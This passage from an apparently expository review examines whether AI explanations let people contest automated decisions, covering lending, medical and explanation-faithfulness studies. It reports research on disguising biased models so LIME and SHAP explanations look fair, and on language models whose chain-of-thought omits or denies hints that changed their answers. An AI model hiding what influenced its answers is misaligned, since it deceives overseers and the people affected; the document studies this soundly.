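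All this would cost lenders money. They would have to train many models, reveal something about them by answering queries, and read what applicants submit. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without such evidence the right to contest may be meaningless, and that a lender that can't provide it perhaps should not automate the decision. They leave open who would mediate when the interests of the lender and the applicant conflict.

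### Counterfactuals as grounds for a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and require an explanation to provide only the first. An explanation that proves nothing about the applicant's own case may still meet this standard if it shows a serious possibility of error.

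Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that may be enough to contest the decision. This does not conflict with the proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately left discrimination out.

Choosing the right counterfactual is difficult. Advice for recourse concerns things people can change, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race, sex and age, so one explanation will rarely serve both purposes. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience or if he had been white. An employer that reported only the smallest change would mention the experience. Discrimination can also depend on a combination of traits, so that an applicant would have been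 hired as a white man, but not if only their race or only their sex had been different. With ten yes-or-no traits, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

Counterfactuals reveal errors in the data only by luck. The refused borrower would spot the mistake if the lender's counterfactual included the missed payment, but not if it included only the income target. Huang and Grote conclude that it is easier and safer to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

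A counterfactual can also help someone find overruling evidence. In another of their examples, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to give him too much iron. He has good grounds to say the pattern does not apply to him, but he needs to know enough medicine to see the connection.

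Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and earlier disputes. The lender would have to limit the number of questions to protect private data and the model itself. Case workers would also be expensive. Without such support, Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals can do much to help people contest a decision.

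### Impact assessments, audits and human review

Other members of this camp would rely more on institutions and less on individuals. Edwards and Veale favoured the GDPR's impact assessments, which require organisations to examine a high-risk system before they use it. If the assessment finds a high risk, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the system. Edwards and Veale also suggested certifying the software, or the whole procedure in which people use it, with different standards for housing, policing and other fields.

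They also took ideas from American legal scholars. Danielle Citron had proposed that government agencies regularly test their systems for bias, keep audit trails, and employ hearing officers who explain in detail how far a decision relied on a computer. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz wanted a neutral arbiter to investigate complaints and examine those audit trails. The arbiter could find a pattern that no single applicant would see and act for people who did not know that software had scored them.

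Edwards and Veale did not think these remedies would work by themselves. Data protection authorities were often short of money and technical staff, and already struggled with ordinary privacy problems. Impact assessments could turn into form-filling. Voluntary privacy seal schemes had a poor record, partly because companies gained influence over the schemes that were supposed to check them.

Huang and Grote raise a different objection, that the people affected lose the chance to act for themselves if independent bodies only certify systems or measure their effects on society. An audit might find that the loan formula works well on average and still leave someone else's missed payment on the applicant's record.

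Auditors and reviewers also need explanations. The American law professor Pauline Kim, whom Selbst and Barocas quote, argues that if nobody can interpret a model, people cannot even discuss whether it relies on acceptable grounds. A loan officer who sees only a score of −1.1 can do little except confirm the refusal. To question it, the officer would need to know that the missed payment decided the case and that the penalty is higher for people on low incomes.

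Selbst and Barocas accept this, and call explanations "necessary but not sufficient". Their reply narrows their disagreement with those who want better explanations. A reviewer needs a faithful account of the mechanism, as well as the applicant's records, the reasons for the lender's rules and the authority to approve the loan.

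## Do the explanations describe how the system decided?

A loan officer who uses an explanation to review a refusal needs the explanation to match what the system did. This is hard to check because a complex model does not come with a list of its real reasons. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose or use tests of explanations, sorts the tests into 41 groups, and finds no consensus on which ones to use. It also warns against judging an explanation by whether it looks sensible. If a heat map of a chest X-ray highlights a corner of the film, either the model relied on the corner or the explanation method misdescribed the model, and the heat map alone does not show which.

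Researchers have got around this by setting up cases where they already know part of the answer. For example, they have deliberately damaged a network, or built a model that uses only race, and then looked at what the explanation showed.

### Image explanations that barely change when the network is wrecked

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's output. In one experiment, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This erases what the network learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change completely. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. If, for example, a method highlights the same areas of a CT scan whether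 the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

The simplest method, the gradient, measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Its maps changed as they should when the researchers randomised layers, and so did GradCAM's. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however many layers were randomised. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The values in its maps changed, but the outline of a bird stayed visible, so someone who only looked at the maps could have missed the difference.

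Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model, and the two looked strikingly similar. An outline of a bird seems a good explanation for the label "bird", even if it comes from a program that cannot recognise birds.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the images. The researchers trained networks to label only one of the two objects in each picture, so they knew which area a correct map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, so its earlier failure is weaker evidence against it than it first seemed. Passing is also only weak evidence in a method's favor, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also produce a different map whenever the weights changed.

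### A biased model that looks fair

LIME and SHAP alter a person's data and record how the model's output changes. Many of the altered records do not resemble any real person, so they may reveal little about how the model treats real people. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest organisation could exploit this. The researchers used COMPAS records and data on crime in American communities to build models that decided by race alone, and German loan data to build one that decided by gender alone. They then disguised the models so that the explanations would look harmless.

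With the simplest disguise, LIME ranked a harmless input as most important in at least 91 percent of test cases in each dataset, while the models' decisions on real records did not change. SHAP was harder to fool. Race or gender dropped from first place in at least 84 percent of cases, but the disguised models made the same decisions as the originals only 75 to 91 percent of the time.

These deliberate deceptions show that a harmless-looking explanation is poor evidence of fairness when the organisation under suspicion supplies the model, though they do not show that lenders do anything similar. A regulator could have caught the COMPAS model without any explanation method, by comparing how often it flagged Black and white defendants. Researchers have since tried to make the methods more resistant to such deception, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

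### Methods that contradict each other

Explanations can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the person.

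The paper measured these concerns with metrics such as feature agreement, the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, the share that also have the same position. Suppose LIME lists a missed payment, income and age as the top three reasons for a refusal, while SHAP lists income, a missed payment and postcode. Feature agreement is two thirds, but rank agreement is zero.

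Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a network trained on seven facts about COMPAS defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods tended to disagree more with more inputs and more complex models. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank agreement of 0.85 when both worked on patches of the image, but the pixel rankings from two gradient-based methods had a correlation of only 0.001.

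In a separate study, another 25 people, about half of them from industry, chose between conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it had appeared, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky here because it favours the explanation that cites prior offences over the one that cites race, even if the model used race. Of the 14 participants who had faced such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The first two groups, 12 people in total, are the 86 percent that the paper describes as lacking a principled approach.

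Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. LIME estimates how the score changes when the applicant's details change slightly, while SHAP compares the applicant with other customers. But a refused applicant who receives either explanation will probably read it as "the reasons". *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them more often. This would reduce the confusion, but methods that agree can still be wrong about the model.

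### What an attribution cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some disagreements between explanation and model are unavoidable for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method with two properties. First, the shares it assigns to the inputs must add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of the reference cases. Second, if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each share must depend only on that input's own curve.

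Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower their score. The argument has four steps:

1. The answer depends only on how the model scores people close to the applicant, but the share of income also depends on how it scores the reference customers, who may be far away.
2. It is therefore possible to keep the model unchanged near the applicant and bend it elsewhere until the share has any chosen value.
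3. Take one model in which more income helps the applicant and another in which it hurts, and bend both until income has the same share.
4. Someone who sees only the share sees the same number for both models, and so cannot tell which one the lender uses.

An invented example with income as the only input shows how this can happen. The applicant earns 30,000 euros and the reference customer earns 60,000. Two models give the applicant 1 point and the reference customer 2 points, so the share of income is 1 − 2 = −1 in each. Between 25,000 and 35,000 euros, one model adds 0.1 points per thousand euros, while the other subtracts 0.1 and reaches 2 points only at a higher income. If the applicant's income rises to 35,000 euros, the score becomes 1.5 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

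The theorem states the limit as

a + b ≤ 1

where a is the chance of correctly recognising a model in which income helps, b is the chance of recognising one in which it hurts, and both are worst cases. A coin flip gives a = b = 0.5, so no way of reading the shares is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

People do read shares this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that such a conclusion is unsafe without further knowledge of the model.

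The theorem applies only to flexible models, which neural networks usually are, and not to linear models, for which the shares give the right answer. It also describes only the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to an input and which way to change that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

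They suggest instead deciding exactly what question needs an answer, then running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether a 5 percent change in one input can move the output by more than 1 percent. By the paper's formula, five random trials find such an effect more than 90 percent of the time. Ten inputs changing together require roughly 20,000 trials, which a computer can still run. A counterfactual explanation also comes from running the model on altered inputs, so the theorem does not undermine a true statement that an income of 36,250 euros would have been enough.

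*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies when inputs carry nearly the same information, such as income and tax paid. Of two equally accurate models, one may rely more on income and the other more on tax. If a lender replaces one model with the other, a ranking of the inputs must either change or be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves income and tax unranked. A lender could honestly cite the two together, but an applicant who receives a single "main reason" can't tell that routine retraining might have changed it.

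### When the explainer wants the decision to stand

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that these ambiguities matter most when the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Developers looking for a fault in their own model want the most informative explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan usually chooses which explanation to give, and it has a reason to prefer the one that is hardest to challenge.

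The bank can choose without falsifying anything, because for a complicated model there is no single true reason that an honest explanation would have to state. It has four kinds of freedom:

- The method: four explanation methods gave clearly different accounts of the same prediction about the same person.
- The settings: the bank picks LIME's neighbourhood and the distance measure for counterfactuals. In a German credit dataset, every person had more than 100 possible counterfactuals.
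- The model: a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions about diabetes, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
- The reference data: as in the earlier loan example, a different comparison group can change the main reason.

An outsider would struggle to notice a bad choice. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations of a 96 percent accurate model were hard to tell apart from those of the same type of model trained on random labels.

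Defenders of post-hoc explanations can reply that rules could remove much of this freedom. A regulator could prescribe the method, settings and reference group, and require the lender to disclose them. Bordt and colleagues partly agree. Researchers have found principled ways to set LIME's neighbourhood and to report how uncertain its results are, and simple checks can rule out methods that ignore the model. Examiners with access to the code and training data could also confirm that the lender used sensible settings, which would prevent the lender from manipulating the explanations directly.

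But the lender would still choose the model. If the network design it picks performs well on its own data, an examiner has little basis for calling that choice improper, even if the design produces explanations that are convenient for the lender. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by checking them for discrimination.

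This is good advice for a regulator, but few refused applicants can run the lender's model. A prescribed method helps them because the lender can no longer try several methods and send the most convenient result. It also makes explanations comparable between applicants. The explanations would still be incomplete, because whoever writes the rule has to choose which question they all answer. Leonelli's more fundamental objection is that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation of the model. This is a strong objection to using such explanations as the sole basis for an appeal. It is weaker when the explanation is only used to find a wrong entry in the file, since the applicant can correct the entry without establishing how much it affected the decision.

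Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this between opposing parties. Rudin's argument for such models, which starts from the unfaithfulness of post-hoc explanations, therefore still leaves the lender some freedom to choose among equally accurate interpretable ones.

### Language models that explain themselves

Large language models can explain their answers in words, and many now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. An official could read how the system reached its conclusion if these steps were a faithful record. But the steps are also output from the model, so researchers have to test whether they include what actually influenced the answer.

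Researchers usually test this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a particular answer, such as a remark that the user prefers it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts their finding that suggested answers and patterns in the order of the correct options swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic extended the test to six kinds of hint and to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so greater detail did not indicate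 a more faithful account. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them in under 2 percent of cases.

Newer models vary widely in how often their reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. Young gave 498 questions to 12 models with publicly available weights, most of them newer than those in Anthropic's study. Across 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, the share of reasoning that mentioned it ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training predicted this share better than its size did. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5 percent for hints that appealed to consistency, compared with 53.9 percent for hints about the user's opinion.

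These percentages are approximate because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between the private reasoning and the final answers was much larger. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the private reasoning, but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. A claimant who receives a letter from a benefits office would normally see only the final answer.

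Some researchers think this test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any written account leaves something out and an omission is different from a false statement. Young also cites an argument that written reasoning can help with monitoring even if it does not fully match the model's internal computation, because it may still reveal dangerous behaviour.

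This is a fair defence of reading the reasoning to look for problems, but it helps the person affected by the decision much less. If a caseworker's remark about a claimant's honesty tipped the decision, a letter that discusses only income and residency may be accurate but leave out the one thing the claimant would want to dispute. Explanations can also contain false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models generated statements that they saw no hints in a question while using those hints to answer it.

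### Different reasons for different people

If a model's stated reasons can differ from what influenced its decision, they may also vary between people in the same situation. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) tested this with 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signalled by a name. Five language models explained the decision in both versions, producing 400 pairs of explanations.

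The study reports significant differences on all eight measures, including length, tone and number of reasons. This result is weaker than it sounds because Veldanda measured the size of each difference and ignored its direction, so any variation between two texts counted as a disparity. Two different names from the same group might have produced similar gaps, but the study did not make that comparison.

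The results that take direction into account are more informative. Only 4 of 25 comparisons were statistically significant, though chance alone would produce about one. Explanations to women were on average 17 words longer than those to men and gave more reasons. Explanations about Muslims gave fewer reasons than those about Christians and used more difficult language, but this result came from only eight scenarios. None of the racial differences was significant. Some individual gaps were still large. For example, the model Qwen3 32B occasionally wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about another in the same situation.

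Every prompt in the study already stated the outcome, so the study did not test how models make decisions. For one measure, the models also had to justify the opposite decision about the same person, and they did so in nearly every case. An organisation could likewise ask a language model to write a letter giving reasons for another system's refusal. Even if the letter read well, that would be no evidence that those reasons had influenced the decision.

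### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on the model's own account. Young mentions studies suggesting that this activity can contain information, missing from the written reasoning, about whether an answer is correct. In principle, a tool that reads this activity could reveal an influence that the model's account omits.

Such a tool might not need a full account of the network's mechanisms. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued one, but now favours research likely to help AI safety within 18 months.

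An explanation drawn from a model's internal activity would still be post-hoc, so it would need the same kind of test as other post-hoc explanations. Hint experiments could provide one, since the researchers know what changed the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it. If the model's weights are secret, outsiders would need the developer's cooperation to run this test.

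## Do the explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can match what the system did and still be useless to someone who misreads it or cannot act on it. The only way to find out whether it helps is to test it with people, which developers of explanation methods seldom do. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites two surveys, one of counterfactual methods and one of the whole field. In both, researchers had tested only about a fifth of the methods on people.

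A good test compares how well people do with advice and an explanation to how well they do with the same advice alone. Otherwise, the benefit of good advice is attributed to the explanation. The test also separates cases where the advice is right from cases where it is wrong. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their average score, even if it also leads them to accept its mistakes, a problem researchers call over-reliance.

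### Laypeople and apartment prices

Supporters of interpretable models expect users to notice when such a model goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula. In the first experiment, some had a formula with two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others had one with eight. Half of each group could read the weights, and the other half saw only the predicted price. The two formulas gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the formula was presented.

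In an experiment on estimating apartment prices, participants who could see a model's two-input formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than participants given an eight-input black box did. For ordinary apartments, participants would on average have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price instead of adjusting it.

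The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to expose a flaw in the formula. The formula added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could read the weights could have seen why, yet they corrected the estimate less than people with a black box. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American median, gave the same result.

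In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own price for every apartment before they saw the model, and those who could read the weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people who could read the weights again did worse than those who couldn't, but with it the two groups did not differ significantly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that people busy with the weights overlook the apartment itself. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

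Readable models can still help people find faults. The researchers designed their misleading case by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for a bathroom. An auditor who examines a model once for faults has a different task from someone who uses it on case after case, and the experiments tested only the user's task. Participants also received a flat fee of 1 to 2.50 dollars, however accurate they were, so they had little reason to study the weights. A lender could still easily adopt both remedies by asking loan officers to record their own view first and by flagging unusual applications.

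### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers and paid them more for correct answers. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose reviews and logic questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84 percent and 65 percent respectively. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases from the review or a short written argument.

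People judging beer reviews were right 82 percent of the time on their own, 89 percent when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88 percent when LIME's highlights also explained that answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

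An average score can hide this. Suppose an AI gets 42 of 50 reviews right and 8 wrong, and an explanation leads someone to accept one more of the right answers and one more of the wrong ones. Their score does not change, but they now accept another eighth of the AI's mistakes. When a lender's system wrongly refuses a borrower, that refusal is like one of those eight mistakes, and the borrower depends on the loan officer to disagree with it.

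Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did 5 percent better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and the researchers think participants may have learned to rely on the AI less. They could learn this because they saw the correct answer after every question, whereas a loan officer never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

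Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because someone may suspect that an answer is wrong without knowing which answer is right.

Bansal and colleagues re-examined earlier experiments that had seemed more encouraging and found that the AI alone had usually outperformed people who used its help. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Participants in such experiments could improve simply by deferring to the AI more often.

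### Clinicians with a biased model

Professionals might be harder to mislead. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely each of three causes was. Each clinician assessed two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

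The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted features outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Clinicians should have seen from this that something was wrong, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

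The table compares this experiment with two others. It gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to clinicians working without AI.

| Task | Clinicians | With AI advice | With AI advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, ordinary model | 457 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 457 | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| Melanoma | 116 | +6.1 | No significant further change |
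| Brain scans | 35 | +5.2 | +6.0 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have a real benefit, but the trial is no basis for hospitals to rely on them to catch a biased model. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model.

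*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the source of the melanoma figures, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their diagnostic accuracy. A hospital that only surveyed clinicians about their trust and confidence would have considered the explanations a success.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes the brain scan experiment. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans, first without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with explanations as well, so practice may account for part of their improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 percent), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

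Some medical studies report better results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* presents explanations as a way to improve diagnosis, but its participants saw only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that led them to always agree with the AI would therefore have produced a perfect score. The paper acknowledges this limit and recommends testing incorrect advice too.

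### Results across hundreds of experiments

A single experiment may have used a poor explanation or an unsuitable task, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

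People's own skill seemed to matter more. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 81 percent of the time on birds and 55 percent on reviews. With the AI, they reached 90 percent on birds but only 69 percent on reviews, which was less than the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the advice. If so, explanations may be most useful to the people who need them least, such as skilled loan officers.

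They suggested that researchers give explanations less attention. That goes a little too far, since their analysis pooled many kinds of explanation. They acknowledged that explanations might work with some types of AI and not others, and that their analysis included too few studies to tell.

More recent evidence is more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the researchers call this comparison exploratory. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

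The finding also covers only the gain over people working alone. In the same data, that gain was larger when the AI was better than the human at the task. Explanations could therefore have raised scores by making people defer to a better AI, as in the early hotel review experiments. People with AI still did worse, by 0.35, than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The form of the explanation may also matter. In a randomised experiment with 2,020 case assessments, radiologists worked either without AI or with a language model that gave one of three outputs: a bare diagnosis, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 percent higher than radiologists without AI. This figure combines the effects of the diagnosis and the reasoning. It is also an average, so it does not show how often convincing reasoning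 led a radiologist to accept a wrong diagnosis.

### Data scientists and their charts

Developers can misread explanations even though they know more about models than loan officers or patients do and can test a suspicion by running the model again. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP charts and the curves of an additive model, and then surveyed 197. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Bansal and colleagues cite this work as evidence that explanations can lead data scientists to trust models too much when considering them for use.

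An alert developer can still use these tools to find problems, such as the text classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" described earlier. But Kaur's study is better evidence of what a bank would get by buying such a tool, because it examines what data scientists typically do with one.

### People on the receiving end

Experiments on people affected by automated decisions usually ask how they feel about a decision instead of testing what they can do about it. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues described invented automated decisions to participants and asked how just they were. Some explanations gave the influence of each input, while others gave the changes that would have altered the outcome, or a similar past case. The form of explanation made a clear difference mainly when participants could compare several. When they saw only one,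 the scenario affected their judgments more than the form did. A refused loan applicant normally gets one letter, so a lender has little reason to expect a particular style of explanation to make its refusals seem fairer.

People may even be satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing, as in the 1978 photocopier experiment. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested this on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They divided 30 people who used a nutrition app into three groups, which received real explanations, empty ones or none. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. With roughly ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference, but it is still a good reason not to judge explanations by how satisfied people are with them.

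The same caution applies to evidence for counterfactuals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise received counterfactuals, LIME explanations or explanations from a third method. Counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Unlike the gain in understanding, the gain in trust may not be a real advantage.

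*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* shows how much such experiments can differ from real life. Eighty psychology students played patients with stomach pain in return for course credit. A simulated system called MediBot.ai told them they had irritable bowel syndrome, and changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease only after weeks of worsening symptoms. A real patient would have been in pain throughout and might have gone to another doctor. For that patient, the most useful explanation could have been one that lowered trust in the first diagnosis.

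None of these experiments measured whether anyone overturned a wrong decision. To measure that, researchers would need a set of refusals that included some they knew were wrong. They could give some applicants an explanation and others only a copy of their data, let both groups appeal, and count how many wrong refusals each group got overturned and how many hopeless appeals it made. Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from real disputes, such as the one over Australian welfare overpayments. Campaigners helped the claimants in that dispute, but participants in online experiments almost never have such help.

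### Lawyers judge four explanations of a refused loan

Few applicants would contest a loan refusal without advice, so it also matters what lawyers can do with an explanation. State and colleagues approached about thirty experts in data protection and AI. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six interviews of about half an hour each. Participants played the internal legal adviser of a bank that had refused a customer a loan using a random forest, which was 81.5 percent accurate on German credit data. They had to judge how well the explanations the bank could give the customer met the GDPR's requirements.

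Everyone saw a SHAP chart of which inputs mattered across the whole model, along with two of three explanations of the individual refusal. The three were a SHAP chart for that customer, several counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and two rules from LORE, one that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval. The table summarises the answers to two of the questions.

| Explanation | Lawyers who saw it | Enough to contest the refusal? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
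|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, this customer | 8 | Evenly divided | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No or unsure | Divided |

The lawyers found the explanations hard to understand, and most doubted that an average customer could use them. One interviewee said the material was difficult "even [for] me, who has read a paper or two". The explanations lacked information the lawyers wanted about the customer's own case, the training data and the percentage at which the bank counted someone as high-risk. With LORE, they could not tell how changes other than the suggested one would affect the result. Two interviewees particularly wanted a justification, because the charts showed how the model reached its result but included no argument that the refusal was lawful.

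The lawyers disagreed most about counterfactuals. One valued being able to check whether the bank had entered the data correctly. Another thought the suggestions seemed "great to make a customer happy", but could not see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Opinions of LORE ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible". The lawyers also disagreed about whether explaining a decision creates a conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's. Nobody raised this concern in the questionnaires, but in the interviews one participant saw "conflicts in many dimensions", while another saw no risk to the bank's competitive position.

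State and colleagues could not say that any of the four explanations complied with the GDPR. They concluded, much as Selbst and Powles had argued, that compliance depends on whether an explanation lets people exercise their rights. They recommend combining information about the whole model with information about the individual case, adding plain text to the charts, and letting readers ask for more detail in stages.

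Nine lawyers are too few to represent the profession. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, most were academics, and some of the questions were leading. The scenario also assumed that the bank was honest, which removes the main reason a customer's lawyer would have to distrust the explanation. Half of the cases were refusals of customers who would have repaid, but the lawyers gave almost the same answers for these as for the correct refusals. One lawyer said they needed to know how the model worked whatever the outcome.

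The participants also disagreed about what an explanation is for. One argued that explanations are meant to show what caused a decision, not whether it was lawful. Another would look first for an efficient procedure, even if no one could understand the rules.

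## What European law now requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has settled part of this disagreement. In two rulings on credit scores, it decided who owes an explanation under the GDPR and what the explanation is for. Legislators have added duties for consumer loans and for AI systems they consider high-risk, but postponed most of the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply.

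### When a score is itself the decision

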